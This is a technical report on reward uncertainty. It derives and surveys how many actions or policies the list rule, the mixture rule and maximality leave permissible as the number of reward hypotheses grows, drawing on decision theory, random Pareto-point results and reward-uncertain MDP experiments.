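# How the set of permissible actions grows with the number of reward hypotheses, and what that asks of human overseers

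## Reward hypotheses and three ways to define a permissible action

A reward function assigns a number to every action open to an agent, and the textbook agent picks the action with the highest number. In problems with many steps, the same idea applies to policies, which are plans that specify an action for every situation the agent may meet. People who build AI agents often cannot say which reward function is right, so an agent can keep several candidates, called reward hypotheses, and rule out only the actions that do worse on all of them. The remaining actions form the permissible set. Its size depends on how many hypotheses the agent keeps and on what "do worse on all of them" means, which decision theorists have defined in more than one way.

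### Where the hypotheses come from

Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers a reward function from watching someone act, but many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives everything the same reward fits any behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) therefore work with the feasible reward set, which assigns no probabilities to its members. It contains every reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal or, for an imperfect demonstrator, falls short of optimal by no more than a stated amount.

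More data of the same sort need not narrow the reward hypotheses to one function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that an expert's behaviour in a given environment determines the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential", roughly a bonus that the agent gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it. Two reward functions that differ only in this way lead to the same behaviour in that environment, so observing the expert there cannot distinguish them. They can lead to different behaviour when the environment changes.

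Some of the disagreement may also come from the person. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study the assistance game, a model in which a robot tries to serve a utility function that only the human knows. In their version, the human may find two options incomparable. If the robot's designers make her choose anyway, she may choose one option today and the other next week, and she will look irrational to the robot. Asking her more questions of that kind would not help the robot.

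A Bayesian would put a probability on each hypothesis and maximise the average reward. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued for decades that a rational person need not always do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise belief quotes his view that a precise probability can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the evidence. It also gives the opposite view of Richard Jeffrey, who was content to spread his probability evenly and thought this described his uncertainty accurately.

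When someone picks a single probability for want of a better idea, that arbitrary choice can determine which action they take. In an example from *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007), a gambler may choose one of six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. The second bet has the highest expected payoff if the chance is below 40%, the third if it is between 40% and two thirds, and the first if it is higher.

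If one reward hypothesis ranks action A highest and another ranks action B highest, both are candidates, and without weights on the hypotheses there is no single best action. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that nobody should take an action when an alternative does at least as well in every case and better in some. The paper describes choosing among the remaining actions as the hard part.

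### The rules

Write $r_1,\dots,r_m$ for the reward hypotheses and $r_i(a)$ for the score of action $a$ under hypothesis $i$; there are $n$ actions. The narrowest of the three rules, the list rule, permits an action if it has the highest score under at least one hypothesis on the list:

$$P_{\text{list}}=\{a:\ \text{for some } i,\ r_i(a)\ge r_i(b)\ \text{for every action } b\}.$$

The mixture rule also consults weighted averages of the hypotheses. A mixture scores an action at $\sum_i w_i r_i(a)$, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. An action passes if some choice of weights puts it on top:

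$$P_{\text{mix}}=\{a:\ \text{for some } w,\ \textstyle\sum_i w_i r_i(a)\ge \sum_i w_i r_i(b)\ \text{for every } b\}.$$

Maximality throws out an action only when one single alternative beats it on every hypothesis. What remains is the set of undominated, or maximal, actions:

$$P_{\text{max}}=\{a:\ \text{there is no } b \text{ with } r_i(b)>r_i(a)\ \text{for every } i\}.$$

The list rule and the mixture rule apply the same idea, which comes from Levi, to two different sets. In *On indeterminate probabilities*, Levi (1974) required any acceptable option to be best under at least one member of the set, and he called such options E-admissible (E for expectation). He wanted the set to include mixtures because he held that someone torn between two views should treat averages of the two as possible ways to resolve the conflict, and not rule them out in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy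 describes his reasons for singling out linear averages as less than clear.

Peter Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) made maximality prominent, but the term is older. Levi's *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) traces it to Amartya Sen's work on social choice.

Levi's 1974 rule and Walley's rule were made for sets of probability distributions over states of the world, where each distribution gives an action an expected utility. Neither rule depends on where these numbers come from, so scores under reward hypotheses can replace expected utilities without changing the definitions. The translation is exact when the unknown state of the world is which reward hypothesis is true and the set includes every distribution over the hypotheses. An action's expected utility is then a mixture of its scores under the hypotheses, so Levi's rule becomes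 the mixture rule. Walley's rule becomes maximality as defined above, because one action beats another under every distribution exactly when it beats it under every hypothesis.

Levi had already stated both rules for sets of permissible utility functions in his 1999 paper. In *Dynamic Programming for Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Gain*, De Cooman and Troffaes apply both to planning problems in which the planner knows exactly how the system will respond to each control and is unsure only about the gains.

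The sets are nested, with $P_{\text{list}}\subseteq P_{\text{mix}}\subseteq P_{\text{max}}$. The first inclusion holds because an action that is best under hypothesis $i$ is also best under the mixture that gives $i$ all the weight. For the second, if some action $b$ beats $a$ on every hypothesis, then $\sum_i w_i r_i(b)>\sum_i w_i r_i(a)$ for any mixture, because the weights are nonnegative and at least one is positive. An action that is best under some mixture must therefore be undominated, which proves the second inclusion.

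(Ties complicate this a little. Walley's own version of maximality also throws out an action that some alternative matches on part of the list and beats on the rest. An action of that sort can tie for first place under one hypothesis, which makes it E-admissible but not maximal in his sense.)

### Five actions

Take two hypotheses and five actions, with the scores below.

| Action | Score under $r_1$ | Score under $r_2$ | Average at equal weights | List rule | Mixture rule | Maximality |
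|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | permits | permits | permits |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | permits | permits | permits |
| C | 7 | 2 | 4.5 | excludes | excludes | permits |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | excludes | permits | permits |
| E | 5 | 1 | 3 | excludes | excludes | excludes |

The list rule keeps the two specialists, A and B, but drops D, the only action that scores reasonably well on both hypotheses. This is a drawback if we want the agent to be careful. The mixture rule restores D. If $r_1$ has weight $w$ and $r_2$ has weight $1-w$, then A scores $10w$, B scores $10(1-w)$, and D always scores 6. D scores highest when $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. At equal weights, for example, A and B each score only 5.

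No weight gives C the highest average. C's average is $2+5w$, which is at least D's 6 only when $w$ is at least 0.8, and at least A's $10w$ only when $w$ is at most 0.4. But maximality permits C because no single action beats it under both hypotheses. A does worse than C under $r_2$, and B and D do worse under $r_1$. Maximality excludes E because C beats it under both hypotheses (7 against 5, 2 against 1), as does D. Because the rules are nested, the two narrower ones exclude E too, and it is the only action that all three exclude.

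"Equal weights" is meaningful only if the two hypotheses share a unit. Reward functions inferred from behaviour have no natural unit, so Kim and colleagues fix a scale by convention. The permissible sets do not depend on that scale. If we multiply every $r_2$ score by 100, D still scores highest for some weights, though the range of those weights moves to roughly 0.985 to 0.993. The comparisons that maximality uses do not change.

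### The argument over C

Levi and Walley disagree about whether an agent should regard C as permissible. Levi objects that maximality considers only which options beat which, and ignores by how much. He compares two decisions. In the first, a person may take either of two mirror-image gambles, each paying \$55 in one state and losing \$45 in the other, or refuse both and get nothing. At even odds each gamble is worth \$5, and at any other odds one of them is worth more, so refusing is never best. In the second decision, each gamble pays \$45 in one state and loses \$55 in the other. At even odds both gambles lose money on average, so refusing is best. Maximality permits refusal in both decisions, because no option beats another in every state. E-admissibility permits refusal only in the second, where it is best at some odds.

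One advantage of maximality is that an action permissible against each alternative alone is also permissible when all the alternatives are available together. E-admissibility lacks this property. When mixtures are allowed, C is permissible against each of A, B and D alone, but not when A and D are both available. Levi knew this and considered it neither a virtue nor a vice.

The gap closes if the agent may randomise. Choosing between A and D by a fair coin toss gives expected scores of 8 and 3, which beat C's 7 and 2 on both hypotheses. Troffaes uses the same kind of argument against one of his six bets, which pays 2.35 whichever way the coin being bet on lands. Maximality permits this bet, but a gambler who takes the second bet with probability 20% and the third with probability 80% can expect 2.4 on either result. Troffaes concludes that "perhaps" the sure 2.35 should not count as optimal.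 Without randomisation, though, it is the only bet that satisfies the cautious rule of maximising the worst expected payoff.

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld, Levi et al., 2003) credits the general result to Walley. E-admissibility and maximality permit the same options if the menu includes every randomised combination of its options and the set of probabilities is convex and closed (it contains its own boundary). The paper also gives a counterexample for a set with part of its boundary missing. The set of all mixtures of a finite list of reward hypotheses is closed, so the mixture rule and maximality agree for an agent with such a set once randomising is allowed.

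That is a weaker reason to drop C than it looks. Levi thought that menus containing every mixture of their options were the exception, and pointed out that if they were the norm, nobody could face a choice between just two options. A software agent can easily draw a random number, but after the draw it must still do either A or D. If it does A, it scores zero under $r_2$, whereas C is certain to score 2. A person could reasonably prefer C. Randomising also enlarges the menu. C is no longer permissible, but every lottery between A and D, and every lottery between D and B, is.

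### What the rules leave open

Under all three rules, adding a hypothesis can enlarge the set of permissible actions but never shrink it, a property Troffaes notes for E-admissibility and maximality. An action that was best under some hypothesis still is, and an action that was dominated may no longer be dominated once the new hypothesis is included. For example, if the agent gains a third hypothesis that ranks E first, all three rules permit E.

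Unlike the permissible sets, rules that pick by the worst case usually return one action, however little the agent knows. In the example, they pick D because its lowest score, 6, is the highest of any action's. But these rules compare scores under $r_1$ with scores under $r_2$, which requires a common unit that the permissible sets don't need. They also ignore every score an action gets except the one under its least favourable hypothesis.

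An agent that declines to do this is left with a set of permissible actions, but it can take only one. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), on health-economic decisions, notes that E-admissibility and maximality need a further convention for choosing among the options they return. Benavoli and colleagues favour deferral, where the agent puts the choice to a human. They prove that a robot will stay under the supervision of an imperfectly rational human only if it models its uncertainty about what she wants. The remaining questions are how large the permissible set becomes as hypotheses are added, and what happens if a human must settle every choice it leaves open.

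## How fast the set grows when hypotheses are independent

The number of actions an agent can rule out depends on the scores, so a growth law needs an assumption about them. The simplest is that every score $r_i(a)$ is an independent random draw from a continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and an action's rank under one hypothesis carries no information about its rank under another. Real reward hypotheses are rarely independent. Those fitted to the same behaviour agree on a lot, which slows the growth, and some are directly opposed, which speeds it up. But the independent case has exact answers and shows how much the choice of rule matters.

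Several fields have studied this random table under other names. Statisticians treat each action as a point with one coordinate per hypothesis, and call the undominated points maxima or Pareto points. Economists study the same table in random games. Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, consider a player with $n$ actions who does not know which of $m$ actions the opponent will take. The agent faces the same problem, with reward hypotheses in place of the opponent's actions.

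### The list rule

Each hypothesis has exactly one best action, so under the list rule $m$ hypotheses permit at most $m$ actions. They permit fewer when two hypotheses happen to share a favourite. A given action is best under a given hypothesis with probability $1/n$, so it fails under all $m$ of them with probability $(1-1/n)^m$. The expected size of the permissible set is therefore

$$n\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)^m\right).$$

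For 100 actions, the expected size of the set is 9.6 with ten hypotheses and 63 with a hundred (own calculation). Permitting every action takes many more hypotheses, because later ones mostly repeat actions already in the set. When only one action is missing, each new hypothesis adds it with probability 1/100, so adding it takes 100 more hypotheses on average. The average total is $100\,(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{100})$, or about 519 hypotheses.

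An agent that uses the list rule therefore permits only a small share of its actions when it has far fewer hypotheses than actions. With 40 hypotheses and a million actions, it can rule out at least 999,960 actions. These include every action that does fairly well under all the hypotheses but best under none, such as action D in the five-action example.

### Counting undominated actions

Maximality has no such cap. Let $A(n,m)$ be the expected number of undominated actions. With one hypothesis, only the top-scoring action is undominated, so $A(n,1)=1$.

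For more hypotheses, sort the actions by their scores under the last hypothesis, best first, and work down the list. Only an action higher up can beat the $k$-th action on every hypothesis, because everything below it already does worse on the last one. So the $k$-th action is undominated exactly when none of the $k-1$ above it beats it on all of the other $m-1$ hypotheses. The last hypothesis carries no information about the others, so each of these $k$ actions is equally likely to be undominated among the $k$ on the remaining hypotheses. That probability is $A(k,m-1)/k$. Adding up over the list gives

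$$A(n,m)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{A(k,m-1)}{k},\qquad A(n,1)=1.$$

Hwang and Tsai (2018), in *Multivariate records based on dominance*, explain the sum this way, treating the $k$-th action as a kind of record. Alon and colleagues derive the same recurrence and write that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied it before. That seems to be wrong, because Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, list an equivalent formula among the well-known ones.

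Suppose there are two hypotheses and the actions are ranked from best to worst under one of them. The $k$-th action is undominated if it has the best score so far under the other hypothesis, which happens with probability $1/k$. The expected number of undominated actions among $n$ is therefore $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$, which grows roughly like $\ln n$ and is 5.2 for 100 actions. The standard deviation across random tables of 100 actions is about 1.9 (own calculation).

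For any fixed number of hypotheses and a very long list of actions, the expected number approaches

$$\frac{(\ln n)^{m-1}}{(m-1)!}.$$

Results of this kind go back to Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel (1966). Bentley and others (1978) studied the same average for its use in algorithms. The table gives expected set sizes for 100 actions, calculated here from the two exact formulas, alongside the approximation.

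| Hypotheses $m$ | List rule | Maximality | Fixed-$m$ approximation to maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 14.3 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 27.9 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 43.9 | 18.7 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 59.4 | 17.3 |
| 8 | 7.7 | 82.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 93.8 | 2.6 |

With ten independent hypotheses and a menu of 100 actions, maximality excludes only about six actions, while the list rule excludes about ninety. The set permitted by maximality grows fastest around the fifth hypothesis, which adds 16 actions.

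The approximation in the last column falls after $m=5$, which must be an error because an extra hypothesis can never shrink the set. The formula is accurate only when $m$ is small compared with $\ln n$, and $\ln 100$ is 4.6. Alon and colleagues prove that the formula always gives a lower bound, and that adding up its values for $1,2,\dots,m$ hypotheses gives an upper bound. For five hypotheses and 100 actions, the bounds are 18.7 and 51.2, and the true value of 43.9 is much nearer the upper one.

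Having more actions to choose from helps an agent with few hypotheses. With three hypotheses, about 14 of 100 actions are permissible, but only about 104 of a million (own calculation). The permissible share depends on the number of hypotheses relative to the logarithm of the number of actions.

### When most actions are undominated

Let $u_i$ be the probability that a randomly drawn rival beats a given action under hypothesis $i$. Since the hypotheses are independent, the rival beats it under all of them with probability $u_1u_2\cdots u_m$. Each $u_i$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so $-\ln u_i$ averages 1, and the product for a typical action is roughly $e^{-m}$. Among $n$ actions, about $ne^{-m}$ will therefore dominate a typical action, and this number drops below one when $m$ exceeds $\ln n$.

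Jacobovic and Zuk prove this. As the menu grows, the chance that a given action is undominated tends to zero if $m$ stays below $\ln n$ by a constant factor, and to one if $m$ stays above it by a constant factor. A cruder argument by Alon and colleagues also shows that nearly all actions are undominated, but it applies only from about $\log_2 n$ hypotheses, which is 1.44 times as many.

On menus of realistic size, the share of undominated actions rises gradually as hypotheses are added. Jacobovic and Zuk quote an approximation by Hwang in which, for $n$ actions, this share follows the cumulative distribution of a normal variable with mean $\ln n$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\ln n}$. The approximation is for very long menus. For 100 actions and five hypotheses it gives 57%, but the true value is 44%. By direct calculation, the share passes one half between five and six hypotheses for 100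 actions, and between 14 and 15 for a million. With 20 hypotheses, nearly 90% of a million actions are undominated.

### When the last exclusions disappear

"Most actions are permissible" is a weaker claim than "every action is permissible", and the second needs almost three times as many hypotheses. The reason is short. Under each hypothesis, one given action beats another with probability one half, so it beats it under all $m$ with probability $2^{-m}$. There are $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of actions, so the expected number of pairs in which the first dominates the second is

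$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2^m}.$$

This drops below one at about $m = 2\log_2 n \approx 2.885\ln n$. For 100 actions, which form 9,900 pairs, that happens at about 13 hypotheses. For a million actions, it happens at about 40.

If the expected number of such pairs is far below one, there is probably none. A large expected number doesn't by itself make a pair likely, since the average could come from rare tables with very many dominating pairs. Ilienko and Jin (2026) rule this out in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*. Pairs with no action in common behave independently, and they show that pairs with an action in common cause too little dependence to matter. They conclude that, at $2\log_2 n+c$ hypotheses, the number of dominated actions follows a Poisson distribution with mean $2^{-c}$ when the menu is long. For a million actions and 40 hypotheses, the mean is about 0.9, so the chance that the agent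 can rule out no actions is about 40%. With 45 hypotheses, that chance is about 97% (own calculation).

*From Gaussian to stable and back* (Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues, 2026) credits the location of this threshold to Bollobás and Brightwell, who were studying chains of points, each smaller than the next in every coordinate. When one action dominates another, the two form a chain of length two.

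The two thresholds differ because the product $u_1\cdots u_m$ is around $e^{-m}$ for a typical action, but its average over all actions is $2^{-m}$, which is far larger. A minority of actions with somewhat poor scores under nearly every hypothesis pulls the average up. Maximality can still exclude these actions after it has stopped excluding typical ones. With a million actions and 30 hypotheses, the expected number of dominating pairs is 931, so the agent rules out fewer than one action in a thousand.

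Ilienko and Jin also describe the last actions to remain excluded as hypotheses are added. Under any one hypothesis, such an action's score is distributed like the lower of two random draws, so on average a third of the other actions score below it. Its scores need not be very low under any hypothesis. The agent can reject it only because one other action scores higher under every hypothesis, and near the threshold there is almost never a second action that does. Actions beaten under every hypothesis by two or more others disappear earlier, at roughly $e\ln n$ hypotheses less a small correction, or about 36 for a million actions.

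If scores were independent across hypotheses, maximality could not be relied on to exclude even terrible actions. It would certainly exclude an action in the bottom 1% under every hypothesis, but independent draws almost never produce one. An action that is disastrous under several hypotheses would very likely be near the top under some other, and maximality would permit it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues study how much the number of dominated actions varies around its average before the threshold. For most numbers of hypotheses, it follows a bell curve. The exception is between about $2.32\ln n$ and $2.46\ln n$ hypotheses, where a rare action that scores well on every hypothesis can dominate so many others that the count occasionally jumps sharply. That range is less than one hypothesis wide for 100 actions and only about two wide for a million, so the averages above are a fair guide.

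### Ties, policies and designed games

Ties don't occur with continuous scores, but they do with coarse scores, and they change the counts a lot. Suppose there are two hypotheses and 100 actions, and each action passes or fails under each hypothesis with equal odds. Maximality excludes only the actions that fail under both hypotheses, so it permits about 75, compared with 5.2 for continuous scores. Walley's version, which is stricter about ties, permits only the 25 or so that pass under both (own calculation).

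Jacobovic and Zuk use an even stricter definition, under which even an exact duplicate removes an action. They prove that, under this definition, coarse scores change the $\ln n$ threshold by at most a constant factor. If scores are pass-or-fail and both outcomes are equally likely, the threshold is about $2.9\ln n$.

Independence between actions is a separate assumption, and for policies it is plainly false. A policy that settles 20 yes-or-no situations is one of about a million, and two policies that differ in one situation will usually get similar scores. Goyal and Rademacher (2011), in *Lower Bounds for the Average and Smoothed Number of Pareto Optima*, analyse a model that fits this case. Each of $N$ yes-or-no choices has a random value under each objective, drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero, and a plan's score is the sum of the values of the choices it says yes to. With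 $m$ objectives the expected number of undominated plans is at least

$$\frac{1}{2^{m-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

For 20 choices and three objectives, this bound is 48. If the same number of plans had independent scores, the count would be 105 (own calculation), so the dependence between plans cannot cut the number by much more than half. Goyal and Rademacher note that their bound grows at essentially the same rate as the count for independent points.

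The number of policies doubles with each yes-or-no situation they cover, so $\ln n$ is no longer small. If the growth law for independent scores held for policies covering 100 such situations, most policies would be undominated only once there were about 70 hypotheses. With fewer hypotheses, the agent could reject nearly all the policies, but an enormous number could still remain.

Alon and colleagues also compared random games with 86 symmetric games from six sets of laboratory experiments, each with three actions per player. They found that repeated elimination of dominated actions removed less from the experimental games than from the random ones. The experimental games are tiny and were not chosen at random, but the comparison gives no reason to think that random tables exaggerate how many actions survive.

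### Admitting mixtures

The list rule and maximality use only the order of the scores under each hypothesis. The mixture rule adds scores from different hypotheses, so the growth of its permissible set also depends on the sizes of the scores. The following estimate is this report's own calculation, not a published theorem, and assumes that the scores are drawn from the standard normal distribution.

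For an action with scores $x_1,\dots,x_m$, the mixture that favors it gives each hypothesis with a positive $x_i$ a weight proportional to $x_i$ and gives the others no weight. Let $L^2$ be the sum of the squares of the positive scores. Before the weights are scaled to sum to one, the action's total is $L^2$, and each rival's total is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $L$. The action therefore comes first if $L$ exceeds the largest of $n-1$ standard normal draws.

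About half of the $x_i$ are positive and their squares average 1, so $L^2$ is about $m/2$. The largest of $n$ standard normal draws is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ when $n$ is large. A typical action therefore wins under its own flattering mixture once $m/2>2\ln n$, that is, once

$$m>4\ln n.$$

For a million actions, the crossing comes at about 55 hypotheses. For 100 actions the formula gives about 18, but with so few actions it underestimates the action's chances. The best of 99 normal draws averages 2.5, while the approximation gives 3.0, so the crossing is nearer 13.

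Some other mixture might make the action permissible with fewer hypotheses, but only slightly fewer when the menu is long. For any non-negative weights, the action's advantage is at most $L$ standard deviations of its rivals' totals, so other weights help only if every rival happens to be weak under them. When $n$ is exponentially large compared with $m$, as it is here, a given mixture is so unlikely to lack a rival close to $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ that a fine grid covering all the mixtures almost surely contains no such mixture. A typical action should therefore be best under no mixture if $m$ is clearly below $4\ln n$.

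A closely related result concerns convex hulls. If each action is plotted as a point with one coordinate per hypothesis, the convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains all the points. A new point lies outside the hull exactly when some weights, positive or negative, give it a higher total than every old point. *Threshold for the expected measure of the convex hull of random points* (Pafis, 2023) finds how many points are needed for the hull to cover nearly all of the probability. For normal coordinates, it takes about $e^{m/2}$ points. So a typical new action falls outside the hull, and is best under some weights, once $m$ exceeds $2\ln n$.

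The flattering-mixture argument gives the same answer if negative weights are allowed. All the $x_i$ then contribute, so $L^2$ is about $m$ and the condition becomes $m>2\ln n$. This agreement is good evidence for the method, but Pafis's theorem does not cover the restriction to non-negative weights, which doubles the number of hypotheses required.

The restriction to nonnegative weights matters because negative weights would reward an action for doing badly under some hypothesis. Goyal and Rademacher use a theorem that every corner of the convex hull is undominated once the signs of suitable coordinates are flipped. Bentley and others had used the same idea in the opposite direction, to bound the number of corners by the number of undominated points. There are $2^m$ ways to choose the flips, and only the one that flips nothing corresponds to the original reward hypotheses, so it is much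 easier for an action to be a corner of the hull than to be best under a mixture.

Allowing mixtures of hypotheses removes the cap that kept the list rule selective. With a million actions and 60 independent hypotheses, the list rule permits at most 60 actions. The mixture rule permits well over half a million, and maximality almost certainly permits all of them (own calculation). If an agent starts with a short list of hypotheses and then also allows any weighted mixture of them, its permissible set grows from one that a person could review to one too large for anyone to read.

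The constant 4 is specific to the normal distribution. For scores spread evenly over a fixed interval, the convex-hull threshold that Pafis cites from Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid works out to about $1.3\ln n$ hypotheses instead of $2\ln n$. *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes* (2022) studies the same question for log-concave distributions, which include the normal distribution and allow dependent coordinates. It gets a sharp threshold only under further conditions on the distribution.

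An agent that uses maximality can exclude more actions if it also compares each one with randomised choices between actions. The individual actions that remain undominated are then the ones that the mixture rule permits. David Pearce proved this for games in 1984, and *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) uses his version. The estimate implies that with a million actions and 20 hypotheses, randomising excludes most of the individual actions that maximality would otherwise permit, but with 60 hypotheses it excludes only a minority.

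## How shared structure among hypotheses changes the growth

When scores are independent, each new reward hypothesis puts the actions in an unrelated order, so ten hypotheses are enough to leave nearly all of 100 actions undominated. Hypotheses that come from the same evidence overlap. If they share a common component, the permissible set still grows, but much more slowly, and the growth can stop altogether if they differ only in how they weigh a few known considerations.

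### A common component

Suppose the score of action $a$ under hypothesis $i$ is

$$r_i(a)=c(a)+e_i(a),$$

where $c(a)$ is the same for every hypothesis and $e_i(a)$ is noise that belongs to hypothesis $i$ alone. All these quantities are independent normal draws with the same variance, so any two hypotheses have a correlation of one half.

Action $b$ dominates action $a$ if $b$'s lead in the common component is large enough to outweigh the noise under every hypothesis. Let $C=c(b)-c(a)$ and $E_i=e_i(b)-e_i(a)$. Then $b$ dominates $a$ exactly when $-C$ is smaller than every one of $E_1,\dots,E_m$. These $m+1$ quantities are independent and have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance that $b$ dominates $a$ is therefore

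$$\frac{1}{m+1},$$

whereas with independent scores it is $2^{-m}$. (The argument doesn't need the normal distribution, only that the common component and the noise have the same one.)

With ten hypotheses and 100 actions, an action is dominated by $99/11=9$ others on average, compared with about 0.1 when scores are independent. Poor actions raise this average, and an action whose common component is exactly average is dominated by about four others. By a rough numerical estimate, maximality permits about 20 of the 100 actions, compared with 94 when scores are independent (own calculation).

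Even at a correlation of 0.2, an action is dominated by 1.8 others on average, and at 0.8 by about 23 (own calculation). Correlation also keeps some actions excluded at much larger numbers of hypotheses. With $n$ actions, $m$ hypotheses and a correlation of one half, the expected number of pairs in which one action dominates the other is $n(n-1)/(m+1)$. For 100 actions, this drops below one at about 9,900 hypotheses, compared with 14 when scores are independent.

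In this model, though, a long enough list of hypotheses will make every action permissible, because each hypothesis adds independent noise about every action. Whether that is realistic depends on what the hypotheses disagree about.

### Reward dimension

Designers often write a reward function as a weighted sum of features:

$$r(a)=\theta_1f_1(a)+\dots+\theta_df_d(a).$$

For a delivery robot, the features might be the time taken, the energy used and the risk of damage. The agent knows how each action affects each feature but doesn't know the weights $\theta_k$, so each reward hypothesis is a choice of weights. The reward dimension, which is the number of independent unknown quantities, is at most $d$ no matter how many hypotheses the agent lists.

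Adding a hypothesis whose weights are an average of weights already on the list does not change which actions maximality and the mixture rule exclude, because the new hypothesis is a mixture of the old ones. The list rule can gain an action, but only one that was already permissible under the mixture rule.

Under maximality, adding a million hypotheses that lie between two extreme ones doesn't change which actions are permissible. If every hypothesis is a weighted average of three extreme ones, and scores under those three are independent, about 14 of 100 actions are permissible, and adding more hypotheses of the same kind doesn't increase that number.

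Hypotheses outside the current range can still enlarge the set, but under the mixture rule the reward dimension limits how far. Goyal and Rademacher give an exact count for their model of plans made of $N$ yes-or-no choices, with $d$ features taking the place of the objectives. For given weights, the best plan says yes to exactly those choices whose weighted value is positive. Each choice therefore cuts the space of possible weights in two with a plane through the origin, and a different plan is best in each region between the planes. The number of regions is

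$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

With 20 choices, or about a million plans, three features give 382 regions, four give 2,320 and six give 33,328. These counts allow both positive and negative weights, so they cover every hypothesis that could be built from those features. For long plans, the count grows like $N^{d-1}$, where $N$ is the number of choices and $d$ is the number of features.

### Counts from planning problems

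The most direct measurements concern Markov decision processes, the standard model of planning, in which the agent's action in each state affects which state comes next. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) generated small random problems in which the agent knows only that each reward lies within some interval. They searched for every policy that is best under some reward function within those intervals.

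The algorithm starts with one such policy and changes its action in one state at a time. For each change, it looks for a feasible reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy found so far. If it finds one, it adds the best policy for that reward function to the set. The set is complete when no single-state change to any policy in it leads to a new addition.

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, repeated the exercise with a faster search on larger sets. The table gives the average counts from both papers, with the reward dimension as each reports it.

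| Source | States | Reported dimension | Policies best for some feasible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regan and Boutilier | 64 | 2 | 2.05 |
| Regan and Boutilier | 64 | 4 | 10.2 |
| Regan and Boutilier | 64 | 6 | 760 |
| Regan and Boutilier | 64 | 8 | 6,116 |
| Oh and Kim | 16 | 2 | 30.5 |
| Oh and Kim | 32 | 3 | 716 |
| Oh and Kim | 64 | 3 | 1,252 |
| Oh and Kim | 64 | 4 | 10,697 |

The number of states matters much less. In another experiment, Regan and Boutilier held the reward structure fixed and raised the number of states from 4 to 64. The average count rose only from 3.5 to 11.3, although each doubling of the states squares the number of possible policies. When they instead let the reward for every state and action vary separately, the count exceeded 1,000 in some problems with seven or fewer states.

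Both papers call these policies "nondominated", a term easily confused with maximality. In both, it means that a policy is best under at least one feasible reward function. The feasible functions form a convex set, so their counts are of policies the mixture rule permits. Maximality would permit at least as many. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent pursues several rewards at once, has separate names for the two sets. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the "convex coverage set" contains what is optimal for some weighting of the objectives, and the Pareto frontier contains everything undominated.

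The two papers also seem to count dimensions differently. At 64 states and dimension 4, one reports 10 policies and the other 10,697. Regan and Boutilier attach two numbers to each yes-or-no attribute of a state, one for yes and one for no, and count both as dimensions. But adding the same amount to both numbers raises the value of every policy equally, so only the difference between them can affect which policy is best. With one attribute, the best policy depends only on whether yes is better than no, which explains why they found about two policies. On this reading, their dimensions 2, 4, 6 and 8 correspond to one, two, three and four unknowns.

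If Oh and Kim's dimension already counts unknowns in this way, the results at 64 states are fairly close, at 760 and 1,252 for three unknowns and 6,116 and 10,697 for four. The match is worse for two unknowns and 16 states, where the counts are 7.2 and 30.5. The same reading resolves a discrepancy in the earlier paper. Regan and Boutilier describe the reward in their experiment on the number of states as two-dimensional, but it uses two attributes, which their other experiment counts as dimension 4. Under this reading, the two experiments have similar averages at 64 states, 11.3 and 10.2.

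These experiments, from 2010 and 2012, used tiny, random problems. A faster computer would allow larger problems but wouldn't change the counts for these. Regan and Boutilier ran 20 problems per setting, and the counts varied a lot. At dimension 8, their standard deviation was 5,514, nearly as large as the average. Finding the complete set took 22 hours on average at that dimension and about a second at dimension 2.

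Oh and Kim point out that there could in principle be as many as $|A|^{|S|}$ such policies, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ is the number of states. With five actions and 64 states, that is about $5\times10^{44}$. An agent with four unknowns can thus rule out almost every policy and still have more than 10,000 left.

### Near-equivalent policies

A person facing 10,000 permissible policies might have little at stake in choosing between most of them. Oh and Kim's calculations of minimax regret give some evidence of this. A policy's regret under a reward function is how far it falls short of the best policy for that function, and minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret any policy can guarantee. An exact calculation compares each candidate with every policy that might be best. In their largest problems, which had 10,697 such policies on average, comparing against about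 72 of them brought the error in minimax regret below 5%.

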